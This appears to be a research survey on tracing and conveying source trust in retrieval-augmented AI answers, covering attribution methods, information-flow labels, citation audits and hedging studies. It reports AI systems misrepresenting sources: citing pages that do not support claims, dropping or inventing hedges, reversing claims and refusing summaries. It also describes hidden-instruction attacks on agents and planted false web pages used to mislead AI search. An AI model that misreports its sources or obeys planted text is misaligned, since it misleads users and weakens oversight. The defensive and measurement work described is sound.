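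The cues also differ in how hard they are to use. A model has seen many texts that treat a government agency as more authoritative than a stranger on social media, so it can favour the agency by following that pattern. To use a track record, it has to compare two sources' histories and apply the result to a new dispute. To check a confidence interval, it has to do a calculation it hasn't been prompted to do. A stated accuracy is probably the easiest of these cues to use, and it is also what a RAG system with source ratings would supply.

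Newer OpenAI models respond more to trust cues. GPT-5.4 nearly ignored both track records and stated accuracy, the two GPT-5.6 models responded to stated accuracy, and GPT-6 Sol always followed the better track record. But Qwen3.8-27B used track records no more than Qwen3.5-27B did, so age doesn't explain all of the difference between models. Some of it may come from reasoning, because Zhang and colleagues ran the Qwen models without step-by-step reasoning and the commercial ones with their providers' settings. This is plausible because Ahdritz and Kleiman found that reasoning models were much better at resolving conflicts.

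Labels may well be enough for a system built on a model like GPT-6 Sol to choose between two sources. With an open model like Qwen3.5-27B, the operator would need to repeat the ratings and add a rule, and might still have to train the model or change its attention, both of which an open model allows. The operator can't alter the network of a rented model, and one that behaves like GPT-5.4 may not respond to the ratings. In that case, the practical choices are to resolve the conflict between sources before the model writes or to calculate the answer outside the model.

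## Can a sentence be traced to the sources that shaped it?

Software that calculates trust outside the model has to match each claim to the right documents before it can use their ratings. Suppose an answer reads "The footbridge closed in 2021". If the software matches this claim to the two blogs and detects that the city record contradicts them, the odds rule gives the claim a probability of 0.20. If the software wrongly matches the claim to a city page about another bridge, the claim gets 0.9, and neither the ratings nor the formula would reveal the error.

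### Citation, support and influence

Three different links can connect a document to a claim:

| Link | Meaning | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | The answer names the document as its source | Read the reference |
| Support | The document's text backs the claim | Compare the two texts |
| Influence | The document changed what the model wrote | Remove or alter the document and run the model again |

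The document that supports a sentence isn't always the one that shaped it. Suppose the search also finds a tourist page that mentions the footbridge's demolition in 2021. The model confuses the demolition with the closure, writes that the footbridge closed in 2021, and cites the first blog. Both blogs support the claim, but the tourist page led the model to write it.

For a plain fact like a date, the probability calculation depends on which sources support the claim. If the city record and a blog both give 2019, the claim is equally likely to be true whichever one the model copied. Influence is more useful for finding what comparing texts can't detect, such as which document made the model leave something out or follow a hidden instruction. It can also reveal that the model cited a source it didn't use.

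To confirm that sources support a claim, a checker must do more than find the claim's number somewhere in them. Suppose the documents mention eight of the sixteen years from 2010 to 2025, including the correct one. A checker that accepts any year in the documents would pass 7 of the 15 wrong years. It would also pass every error in which the model confuses two events, because the wrong year comes from the documents.

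### Recording the source before writing

One solution is to store the link before the model writes anything. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, describes CAMS, a system that summarises several news articles in five steps:

1. A language model splits each article into single claims and copies out the words that each claim rests on. Ordinary software then finds those words in the article and stores their position.
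2. The system groups claims that mean the same thing, even across articles, and links claims that contradict each other.
3. A small trained model selects groups that seem important and that their own quotations support, while avoiding repetition.
4. A language model turns the selected claims into prose and ends each sentence with the identifiers of the groups it used.
5. Another model checks whether the quoted passages support every fact in the sentence. The system tries up to twice to repair a sentence that fails, then deletes it.

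The first model copies words because models are bad at counting positions and software can easily find a copied phrase. In Guan's tests, 88% of quotations matched an article exactly and another 9% matched after small corrections. The system discarded the remaining 3%.

Software that compares meanings rates "30 killed" and "47 killed" as very similar, so CAMS merges two claims only if a model also finds that each implies the other. This second check raised the share of correctly paired claims from 71% to 90%.

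In the footbridge example, the two blogs would form one group and the city record another, with a contradiction between them. The only other thing the outside calculation needs is whether one blogger copied the other. Copying could also affect the selection, because CAMS treats a claim as more important when it appears in more documents.

CAMS guarantees that every sentence leads to at least one real passage in a source, however badly the models perform. The guarantee holds because the identifiers refer to a stored table and the system deletes any sentence without a valid one. It doesn't ensure that the passage supports the sentence. Guan lists five ways this can fail and measures how often the steps behind them go wrong:

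| Error | Possible footbridge example | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| The claim misreads its quotation | "Due to close" becomes "closed" | 10% of claims, or 6% after filtering |
| The model fills in the wrong name, date or place | "The crossing" becomes a different bridge | 12% of claims |
| The software finds the right words in the wrong place | "Closed in March" appears under two different years | 4% of quotations |
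| The system merges different claims | "Closed to cyclists" joins "closed to everyone" | 3% wrongly merged |
| The checking model misjudges the evidence | It misses that 2019 and 2021 conflict | Finds 65% of contradictions; 81% of those it reports are real |

These rates can't be added together, because several errors may affect the same claim and later steps catch some of them. Human annotators who judged the final result found that the cited passages fully supported 89% of CAMS's claims, compared with 82% for an earlier system that also selects passages before writing and 68% for a model that cites whole passages. Checking a claim took them 9 seconds with CAMS and 31 seconds with whole passages. Producing the summary with CAMS cost about eight times as much as an ordinary model call, so the method makes most sense where someone will check the claims.

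Guan also tested how much of the benefit comes from recording sources early, using an otherwise unchanged version of CAMS that added citations after writing. Citation precision fell only from 84% to 79%, but 11% of sentences got no citation, and the average number of cited passages per claim fell from 1.8 to 1.3. Adding citations late therefore mostly leaves out sources, and the missing one could be the weak blog that should have lowered the claim's probability.

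Even CAMS doesn't fully track influence. It extracts claims from each article separately, so the other articles can't affect them. But the model that writes the prose receives all the selected claims together and chooses which identifiers to cite. After that, a sentence is linked to its sources only by citations that another model has checked for support.

### Labelling how a source was used

A link is more informative if it also shows what the model did with the source. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GenProve*, trained a model to add a document number, a sentence number and one of three labels for each source sentence it uses:

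- *Quotation* means that the answer copies or closely paraphrases the source.
- *Compression* means that it summarises information from one or more source sentences.
- *Inference* means that it draws a conclusion from them.

If the city record contains "closed in 2019", "The footbridge closed in 2019" is a quotation and "Nobody could use the footbridge in 2020" is an inference. The inference is less certain, because the city may have reopened the bridge for a few months. An outside calculation could apply the source's rating directly to a quotation and lower it for an inference, though Wei and colleagues didn't try this.

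To create training data, they had GPT-4o propose links for existing long answers, and people then screened and corrected the links. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model on 12,540 examples and continued with reinforcement learning on another 5,256. The reward combined a score for how closely the answer resembled a reference answer with a score for how well its links matched the reference links.

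The table gives F1 scores for several models' links against the reference. F1 penalises both wrong and missing links. A link counted as correct only if its document, sentence and label all matched the reference.

| Model | F1 for links |
|---|---|
| GenProve | 51.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 44.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 32.5 |
| GPT-5 | 17.9 |

GenProve scored 92.4 when only the document had to be right, compared with 51 under stricter scoring. The higher score is enough for ratings that apply to whole documents. The labels are less dependable. Models did best on quotations and had much more trouble with inferences, where a reader most needs to see the reasoning.

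Nearly all of the improvement in the links came from ordinary fine-tuning, which raised the link score to 50.5 before any reinforcement learning. When Wei and colleagues rewarded only the links, the score rose to 60.3, but the answers became much less like the reference answers. A developer who wants accurate links therefore also has to check that the answers don't get worse.

GenProve still relies on the model to identify its own sources. The test compares the model's links with links that people approved, and nobody removed a source sentence to see whether the answer would change. A model could write a sentence from memory, find a matching sentence in the documents and get a perfect score.

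### Giving the answer its lowest label

Computer security has a way to track influence that doesn't depend on the model's account. This is label propagation, which dates from the 1970s and often uses just two labels, "trusted" and "untrusted". *SPA* (2026), a security design for AI agents, states the usual safe rule, under which no step is more trusted than the least trusted thing it depends on. With reliability ratings as labels, this becomes

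r_output = min(r_context, r_1, …, r_n)

where r_1 to r_n are the ratings of the inputs and r_context is the rating of whatever caused the step to run. If a blog's remark prompted the system to do a second search, for example, the results of that search can't have a higher label than the blog, even if they come from the city.

For the footbridge, the rule gives min(0.9, 0.6, 0.6) = 0.6. Every sentence in the answer gets 0.6, including one based only on the city record. If the search also returns an irrelevant page rated 0.3, every sentence drops to 0.3. If one document in ten is weak, a set of ten has a 65% chance of containing at least one. In a long conversation, the label can never rise again, because the weak document stays in the prompt.

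*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem "label creep", a term from the security literature. The rule is still a reasonable safety measure, because a language model can use anything in its prompt and nobody can tell from outside which parts it used.

In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) reduce label creep by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. Their system, FIDES, stores the text under a variable name. If the main model needs information from the text, a separate model with no access to tools reads it and answers in a restricted format, such as yes or no. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every hidden-instruction attack in a standard test.

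Restricting answers to yes or no protects against hidden instructions, because an attacker can't fit one into either word, but it doesn't keep out false facts. If a blog wrongly says that a footbridge closed in 2021, a "yes" to the question of whether it closed that year is enough to pass on the error. The security rules are therefore better at controlling what a document can make a system do than at showing how far to believe the document.

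### Regenerating from fewer documents

Siddiqui and colleagues propose a more permissive rule, which counts only the documents that the answer needs. Their system first writes an answer y from all the documents. It then removes the less trusted ones and measures how much less likely the model would have been to write the same answer. The system can drop the lower label if

U(y | all documents) − U(y | trusted documents) ≤ t

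where t is a tolerance that the operator chooses. U is the negative of perplexity, a measure of how much a text surprises the model:

perplexity = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(−1/n)

Here p_i is the probability the model gives to the i-th token. Perplexity is 1 if every p_i is 1, and rises as the tokens become less likely.

If the answer passes the test, the system discards it and writes a new one from the trusted documents alone. The new answer can't contain anything from the other documents because the model didn't see them while writing it, so the label holds even if the system misjudged which documents mattered or an attacker tricked it.

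The footbridge example shows why regeneration is necessary. Suppose the model writes "2021" in an eight-token sentence and is almost certain of the other tokens. It gives "2021" a probability of 0.5 with all three documents and 0.02 with only the city record. Removing the blogs raises the sentence's perplexity from 1.09 to 1.63. With a tolerance of 0.2, which Siddiqui and colleagues used in one test, the system correctly finds that the answer depends on the blogs.

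If the same year appears in a 40-token answer, the perplexity rises only from 1.02 to 1.10. The change is within the tolerance, so the system wrongly finds that the blogs didn't matter. But when it regenerates the answer from the city record, the year becomes 2019, and the higher label is right for the answer the user sees. Testing each claim separately would avoid the original mistake.

Such mistakes were common in tests with two Llama 2 models, which are now old. One test used pairs of reliable and unreliable news articles on similar topics. For 647 of its 3,465 questions, the system could have improved on the lowest label. These are the results when the search found all the relevant articles:

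| Model | Correctly raised the label when possible | Wrongly dropped a needed source, as a share of raised labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 57% | 23% |
| Llama 2 70B | 39% | 19% |

With a more realistic search, the error rates in the last column rose to 30% and 26%. The test also used the known correct answers instead of the models' own, which may have made the task easier. A system that kept the original answer and attached the higher label would therefore mislabel a large share of its answers.

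Siddiqui and colleagues compared their method with asking the model which documents it had used. In a test with 14 documents and many possible combinations, their method found exactly the right combinations for 86% of questions. Asking the model found them for 2% of questions with the smaller Llama and 13% with the larger one. When there were only two documents, asking the larger model worked much better, raising the label in 80% of the cases where this was possible. Current models might do better, but these results are a reason not to rely on a model's own list of sources without checking it.

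For factual answers, the method can produce a label that is too high. Regenerating from the city record alone gives "The footbridge closed in 2019" with a label of 0.9, although the probability given all three documents is 0.80. The blogs had no influence on the new sentence, but they are still evidence against it. A RAG system would need to compare the regenerated claim with the removed documents before deciding how firmly to state it.

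A trusted source can also raise a claim's label by repeating the claim. Siddiqui and colleagues consider this useful because an administrator can approve a suggestion from an untrusted website by confirming it. But if a city clerk copied the closing date from a blog, the date would get the city's label without any new evidence.

### Measuring influence inside the model

Regeneration requires extra model calls and sorts documents only by label. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, measure how strongly each part of the prompt affects each token of the output. Their method, Geometric Information Flow, considers tiny random changes to the embeddings of a stretch of text and calculates how much they would change the model's probabilities for the next token. The score is

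GIF = ½ Σ log(1 + τλ_i)

where τ sets the size of the changes and each λ_i measures how strongly the output responds to a change in one direction. If no change to the text affects the output, every λ_i is zero and so is the score.

Štorek and colleagues prove that

I ≤ GIF + o(τ)

where I is the amount of information that the next token reveals about the change, and o(τ) is an error that shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. In other words, the score doesn't underestimate influence when the changes are small enough. They checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. In practice they use an estimate of a closely related quantity, because the exact calculation is too slow for long prompts.

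The guarantee covers tiny changes, but someone tracing a sentence usually wants to know what would happen if a document were missing or gave another year. The effects of tiny and large changes differ most when the model gives one answer a high probability. For a choice between two years, the response to a small change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of one of them. This is 0.25 when the years are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. A blog post could therefore get a low score even if it alone raised the probability of 2021 from 50% to 99%.

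This is less of a problem when comparing sources for the same word, because the model's confidence lowers all their scores. Štorek and colleagues mostly use the scores this way. They took records of AI agents that had encountered hidden instructions or private information, and checked whether the 50 most influential tokens came from that material more often when the agent had broken the rules. The table gives averages over six models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

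| Method | Hidden instructions (AgentDojo) | Hidden instructions (MSB) | Private information (AgentDAM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Simpler gradient method | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Attention | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

Attention was the worst guide to influence, so the weights that attention scaling adjusts are a poor record of where a sentence came from. The simpler method also measures how the output responds to small changes, but it looks only at the token the model chose. GIF barely beat it, so GIF's main advantage is the proof. The benchmarks don't record which words influenced each action, so the tests don't show how often GIF misses a real dependence.

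The method needs access to a model's internal computation, but that model may not need to be the one that wrote the answer. When Štorek and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to analyse the output of one with 120 billion, a key measure of attack detection changed by less than one point. An operator might therefore be able to trace a rented model's answers with a small open model. This is less likely to work for facts that the larger model learned and the smaller one didn't.

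A GIF score also doesn't indicate whether an influential document supports or contradicts a claim. The blogs could score high both for the words "though two blogs give 2021" and for a plain statement that the footbridge closed in 2021. Software would still have to compare the document with the claim to tell which it does.

*Sightline* (2026) brings calibrated data-flow summaries to applications that contain language models. In ordinary program analysis, a data-flow summary records which inputs of a component can affect which outputs, so other software can follow data through the component without examining it again. Missing links are the error to watch for when using these summaries to track source trust, because a claim that has lost its link to an unreliable blog can get too high a trust label.

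### Claims blended from several sources

When a sentence draws on several documents, only some of them are easy to trace. Guan tested CAMS on 450 statements, each supported by at least two documents. CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources, while the earlier system that selects passages first found 38%. Always citing the two best matches found 57%, but only 55% of those citations were correct, compared with 75% for CAMS. Without its grouping step, CAMS found 31% of the sources.

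Missing a third of the sources can greatly change a claim's probability. For example, the claim "The footbridge closed three years before its replacement opened" draws on a city record and a blog. If the software finds the record but misses the blog, it gives the claim a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.54.

Unlike a plain list of citations, CAMS's groups also show which formula the outside calculation should use. Documents in the same group state the same fact, while a sentence with the identifiers of two groups usually joins two facts. The stored table doesn't show which part of the sentence came from which group, so the software would have to split the sentence first.

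Tests of influence can go wrong when sources repeat each other. Suppose the system finds only the two blogs. If it removes the first, the model still writes 2021 because of the second, and vice versa. Testing one document at a time would suggest that neither had any influence. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this when the blogs have the same label, because their method removes both together.

Other blended sentences are about the sources themselves. "The sources disagree about the year" depends on all three documents, so it gets 0.6 under the safe rule. But anyone can confirm it by reading the documents, however unreliable the bloggers are. The same is true of "One blog gives 2021". Software that passes ratings to claims therefore has to separate a sentence's claims about the bridge from its claims about a document, or it will hedge an attribution it could have checked directly.

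### Claims from memory that acquire a citation

A model could easily rely on its training alone to write the year a famous bridge closed, though it may not be able to do this for a small footbridge. If the system then finds and attaches a supporting page, the reader sees an ordinary citation, even though the page had no influence on the claim.

The claim may still be true, and the page is still evidence for it. But a search for support can succeed even when the claim is false. Suppose one page in a hundred gives the same wrong year, independently of the others. If the system can search 200 pages about the bridge, there is an 87% chance that at least one gives that year. The system has to search just as hard for pages that contradict the claim and include them in the calculation.

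Security labels don't solve this, because they cover documents and usually treat the model itself as trusted. Siddiqui and colleagues propose a method that tests whether a sentence stays just as likely when the untrusted documents are removed. A sentence that the model can write from memory passes this test and gets the label of the trusted documents, even if none of them mentions the fact it states.

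Details from the model's memory can also enter while a system is recording its sources. CAMS requires the model to make each claim understandable on its own, so "the crossing closed to pedestrians in March" needs the name of the bridge and a year. If neither is in the article, the model may supply them from memory or guess. The quotation is real and the stored link leads to the city record, but the year came from the model. Guan's table lists wrong details of this kind at 12%, the most common error in extracting claims and locating their quotations.

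An operator can look for claims that come from the model's memory by asking it the same question without any documents. If the model gives the same year, it may not have needed the page it cites. The software could then treat memory as a separate source with its own rating, much as Pham and Tran's system does with its notes. But the software shouldn't automatically count the page as independent confirmation, because the model may have learned the year from that page during training.

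## Does the wording carry the signal, and do readers use it?

A system can trace "The footbridge closed in 2021" to a blog with a trust rating of 0.6 and still print the sentence without a caveat, so the rating changes nothing the reader sees. Adding "probably" helps only if readers notice the word, understand it roughly as intended, and either lower their confidence or check the source.

### Warnings in current products

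The case that has caused the most trouble so far, a lone document from an unknown source, comes up in practice when people ask about a data void, a topic on which almost no reliable information exists. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested how three AI search products, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, handle data voids. They invented 56 harmless false stories, for instance that small aircraft at the Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one web page about each. They then asked each product about every story in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 answers.

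The planted pages turned up in 31% of the answers. Of these, 149 repeated material from the page and seven only listed the link. Only 40 of the 149 (26.8%) included any warning (see table), such as a remark that the claim was unverified or that the page was not an official source.

| Tone of the question | ChatGPT | Gemini | Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 21% | 6% | 22% | 16% |
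| Excited | 28% | 19% | 31% | 25% |
| Sceptical | 54% | 29% | 43% | 41% |

Sceptical questions drew more warnings but didn't clearly reduce how often the planted page appeared. People who asked what something was, without signalling doubt, got the fewest warnings.

Attribution worked much better than strength of wording. The product linked to the planted page in 144 of the 149 answers, so a reader could in principle have opened the page and found that it was the only source. But about three-quarters of the answers gave no sign that the link needed checking.

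Each product's percentages come from only 13 to 21 answers, so they are rough. The 31% depends on the mix of pages that the researchers published, so it doesn't estimate how often false pages get into answers on the open web. A language model sorted the answers into those with and without a warning, and one researcher checked its work. A mild remark counted the same as a strong warning. Newer models, which may warn more often, have replaced the versions tested, including ChatGPT-5.2.

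### What audits of citations measure

Most audits of deployed systems examine the citations rather than the wording. Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, asked four assistants about 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation, such as health and the war in Ukraine. They looked up the cited sites' credibility, mainly in Media Bias/Fact Check, and had a language model check whether the cited pages supported each statement.

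| Assistant | Citations to credible sites | Citations to sites with low credibility | Statements that the cited pages support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86% | 0.7% | 86% |
| Qwen Chat | 80% | 1.1% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 2.3% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 2.0% | 85% |

These figures are fairly reassuring, although the first two columns leave out unrated sites, which probably include most local blogs. Small shares can also add up over a conversation with many citations. About 15% of conversations with GPT-5 cited at least one disinformation site, compared with 3.5% for Perplexity.

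The method used by Vykopal and colleagues excludes the sentences that would show whether the wording reflects trust in the source. They put statements that attribute information to someone else, such as "claims circulating online", in a separate category because the checking model tended to mark them as contradicted, and they scored only statements that the assistant made in its own voice. "One blog gives 2021" would therefore not be scored, while "The footbridge closed in 2021" would count as well supported if the assistant cited the same blog.

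*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scored 3,996 pages from 12 systems on eight qualities, including accuracy, neutrality, freshness and whether the page names its author. GPT-5 came first and Perplexity's Sonar Pro was among the bottom three, almost the reverse of the previous ranking. The two audits used different questions, measures and product versions, so both could be right, but an operator shouldn't choose a system based on either one. Gensee, one of the higher-ranked systems, is made by a company where a SourceBench author works. The benchmark deliberately doesn't score the text of the answer, so a flat statement and a hedged one get the same score if they cite the same page.

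An audit can also follow each citation and compare the page with the sentence. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, did this for research reports by 14 models, checking whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. These are four of the results:

| Model | Link works | Right topic | Facts supported |
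|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right subject may reasonably assume that the cited sentence is correct, but for most of these models that assumption would be wrong about half the time. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from two to 150, the share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The method may overstate the problem somewhat, because it assigns a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences the citation wasn't intended to support.

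How firmly a sentence states its claim has little effect on the result of the three checks. If a blog gives 2021 as the year a footbridge closed, a sentence citing that blog passes all three whether it reads "The footbridge closed in 2021" or "One unconfirmed blog post says the footbridge closed in 2021."

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured citations and confidence separately in *DeepTRACE*, so their results show whether the two go together. They tested nine public systems on 303 questions in August 2025. For the 168 questions on debated topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, they counted an answer as overconfident if it gave only one side and a judging model rated its tone 5 out of 5 for confidence.

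| System | Accurate citations | Relevant statements without support in any listed source | Overconfident answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% | 15.2% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% | 19.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% | 0% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 31.4% | 58.9% | 16.4% |

Systems with better citations didn't word their answers more cautiously in this audit. Copilot never gave an overconfident answer by this measure, though its sources supported only a tenth of its relevant statements. GPT-5's deep research mode had the best citations but still sounded overconfident in about one in seven debate answers. Its web search mode had much worse citations and sounded overconfident about as often. The confidence score describes the tone of a whole answer on a debated topic, so the audit doesn't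 show whether individual factual sentences are worded too firmly.

### Scoring whether an answer admits a conflict

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, come closer to measuring the wording. Their method splits an answer into claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. It then calculates

conflict ratio = D⁻ / (D⁺ + D⁻)

where D⁺ is the number of documents that support the claim and D⁻ the number that contradict it. The score for an answer is the average over its claims, and lower is better. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, so an answer can improve its score by mentioning both sides. If the method keeps each footbridge answer whole, the scores are:

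| Answer | Support | Contradict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The footbridge closed in 2021" | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| "The footbridge closed in 2019" | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| "The city's record gives 2019, but two blogs give 2021" | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The method gives the most informative answer a higher score, which ordinary citation checks don't do. But it counts all documents equally, so 2021 scores better than 2019 whatever their ratings. It also can't help when the only source is a blog, because nothing contradicts the blog and an unhedged "2021" gets a perfect score.

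Liu and colleagues applied the method to answers to 100 contentious questions on which the documents disagreed. For the two small versions of GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen3-32B, between 51% and 54% of claims had documents on both sides. Prompts that asked for more balance changed these figures by less than two percentage points, and one prompt made Qwen slightly worse. Telling a model to be balanced therefore seems to have little effect on individual sentences, at least in models of this size.

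### Hedges that disappear

Some documents already contain a hedge, and a model can lose it before any rating comes into play. In medicine this can change what happens to a patient, because "possible pneumonia" may call for another scan while "pneumonia" calls for treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 hospital documents and marked 9,184 places where a doctor's wording shows how certain a finding is. They used five levels:

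- The condition is absent ("no evidence of").
- It is probably present ("likely").
- It is possibly present ("may represent").
- Nobody can tell yet ("unclear").
- The doctor is only testing for it ("rule out").

Three models, GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it in plain language for the patient. A second version of each prompt included instructions to use only information from the source and to keep uncertain statements uncertain.

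They used five measures. The first is the share of findings that appear in the new text at all. The other four give the shares of those findings that keep the same level of certainty, lose their cue and become definite statements, become more certain without becoming definite, or become less certain. The table gives the range across the three models for the first three measures.

| Task and prompt | Findings that appear | Same certainty | Became definite |
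|---|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician, plain prompt | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Summary, told to keep uncertainty | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Version for the patient, plain prompt | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, told to keep uncertainty | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |

Of the findings that appeared in the summaries, 4% to 6% shifted partway towards certainty and only 1% to 2% gained extra hedging. In Claude Haiku's summaries with the plain prompt, about 55 of every 100 findings appeared. Of those 55, about 24 kept their level of certainty and about 23 became definite.

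These figures don't measure hedges alone, because 3,233 of the 9,184 marked places are plain negations such as "no fracture". The benchmark also contains errors, since two reviewers with medical backgrounds checked 891 of the places and judged 82% of them correct on average. Automatic scoring may also miss hedges that a model has reworded in unfamiliar everyday language, most likely in the patient versions, so the true rate of loss could be lower. But the scoring was the same for each prompt, so the gain of 7 to 19 percentage points from the added instruction is good evidence that prompt wording matters.

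The models lost these cues even though they could probably recognise many of them. Du and colleagues showed Gemini 500 of the marked phrases one at a time, and it identified the level of certainty correctly in 78% of cases. It did best on plain negations and worst on "possible". Earlier experiments found a similar gap between the trust cues that models recognise and those that affect their choice of source.

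If the model drops a source's hedge, even a carefully calculated trust score can end up too high. If a clerk wrote "closed 2019 (date uncertain)" in a city record and the model shortens this to "closed in 2019", software outside the model will still give the claim a score of 0.9 because it came from a city record.

### Hedges that appear from nowhere

The opposite error occurs when a document states something firmly and the model weakens it. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the main claim. One document in each pair had a claim that models generally accept and the other had one that they reject, such as a piece of health misinformation. Both presented the claim as the conclusion of a large study. The researchers asked 22 versions of various models to summarise them and measured

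gap = share of accepted claims reported faithfully − share of rejected claims reported faithfully

Softening, such as changing "confirmed" in the source to "claims" in the summary, was one of six types of failure counted. The others were inserting words such as "debunked", adding a correction, treating the document as fiction or satire, refusing, and silently reporting the opposite. A faithful summary followed by a separate disclaimer counted as faithful.

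Every model had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, and reported about two-thirds of the rejected claims faithfully. On safety topics its main failure was refusal, while one large open model reported the opposite of the source almost half the time. Softening became the most common failure when the models were tested on 328 real social media posts containing health misinformation. When asked directly for a summary, seven models misreported 37% to 46% of those posts but almost never reversed a claim. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that claims in informal posts are less forceful, which leads models to weaken them rather than reverse them.

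On opinions and open scientific questions, where models have no settled belief, the gap was close to zero. A model is unlikely to have a belief about when a small footbridge closed, so it would probably repeat a blogger's date as firmly as the blogger gave it. This kind of softening depends on what the model believes, not on the source's rating. An operator who sees hedges around false health claims could easily conclude that the reliability labels work. Swapping the labels, as described earlier, would show whether they do.

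Telling models to be faithful doesn't reliably fix this. The median model improved by 8.8 points, but five of fifteen got worse. Gemma-3 12B had often repeated the claim accurately and then added a separate disclaimer. When instructed not to add any opinion or judgement, it dropped the disclaimers, and its faithfulness on sensitive topics fell by 26.3 points. Changing the training worked better. Rebuilding the examples for one training stage to favour faithful summaries of rejected claims cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points.

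### Two kinds of certainty in one sentence

The models in Du et al. dropped doubts that a source had expressed, while those in Zahraei et al. added doubts that were not in the source. A rule such as "hedge more" would reduce the first error but increase the second. The sentence has to distinguish how sure the author was from how far the reader should rely on the author. The table shows how this might work for a single document about the footbridge.

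| Text of the document | City record, rated 0.9 | Blog, rated 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| "Closed in 2021" | "The footbridge closed in 2021, according to the city's record." | "One blog gives 2021, but there is no official record to confirm it." |
| "Probably closed in 2021" | "The city's record gives 2021 as the probable year." | "One blog gives 2021 as the probable year, but there is no official record to confirm it." |

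All four sentences should preserve the author's certainty. A separate clause states the doubt about the source and the reason for it. With only "may have closed in 2021", the reader couldn't tell whether the clerk was unsure or the system rated the clerk as unreliable.

Hedged wording also affects how a claim should be scored. A rating of 0.9 usually describes how often a source's plain statements are right, so a date that a clerk deliberately marked "probably" shouldn't get the full 0.9. If the dates that clerks mark this way turn out to be correct 70% of the time, the claim should get 0.7. Multiplying that by 0.9 to get 0.63 would count the same doubt twice. The software would need a separate track record for hedged statements, or at least a rule that never gives them more confidence than the author's wording allows.

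Summaries and answers also have different aims. A summary of a blog post should state the blogger's claim as strongly as the blogger did. An answer to a factual question, such as when a bridge closed, should give what the evidence supports, with a caveat if the evidence is weak. In both cases, the system should tell the reader if it changes the strength of a claim.

### What readers make of a confidence label

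Suppose the wording is right. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested how much such signals change people's impressions. In June 2025, they showed 5,151 American adults who use AI at least monthly a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. Half of the answer versions were wrong. Some people saw only the answer, and the rest also saw one of these:

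- a label reading "high" or "low" confidence
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a figure of 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources together with a sentence that made the answer sound more or less certain

Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5 before learning whether it was correct. Among those who saw some sign of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. The averages for correct and incorrect answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The signal therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's actual correctness did, and neither had much effect. If readers had taken 85% and 30% at face value, the difference would probably have been far larger.

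The experiment found no clear difference between the formats in how strongly the confidence level affected perceived accuracy. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, they no longer needed a signal, and the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. On average, trust fell more among participants who had seen high confidence than among those who had seen low confidence, so overstating confidence also harms the operator.

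A label may have so little effect because people disagree about what it means. Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight users aged 16 to 29. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and some as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so there was no need to check it again. That interpretation is risky because people who hold it may skip the checking that the label should guide. Several participants switched between meanings during their interview. Interviews with eight young people can't show how common each interpretation is.

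Showing a source's rating as a confidence score would give the score another possible meaning. "Confidence 60%" next to a date taken from a blog could describe the blog, the claim or the model. "This blog has been right about 6 in 10 dates we checked" is longer but harder to misread, though it requires the operator to have checked those dates.

Readers say they want sources more than scores. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users, also by Warren and colleagues, about 95% said they verify answers some of the time. Their most common methods were searching online and looking at the sources the chatbot provided. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom. People may well overstate how often they check, and some interviewees admitted skipping the sources when in a hurry.

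### Making it cheaper to check

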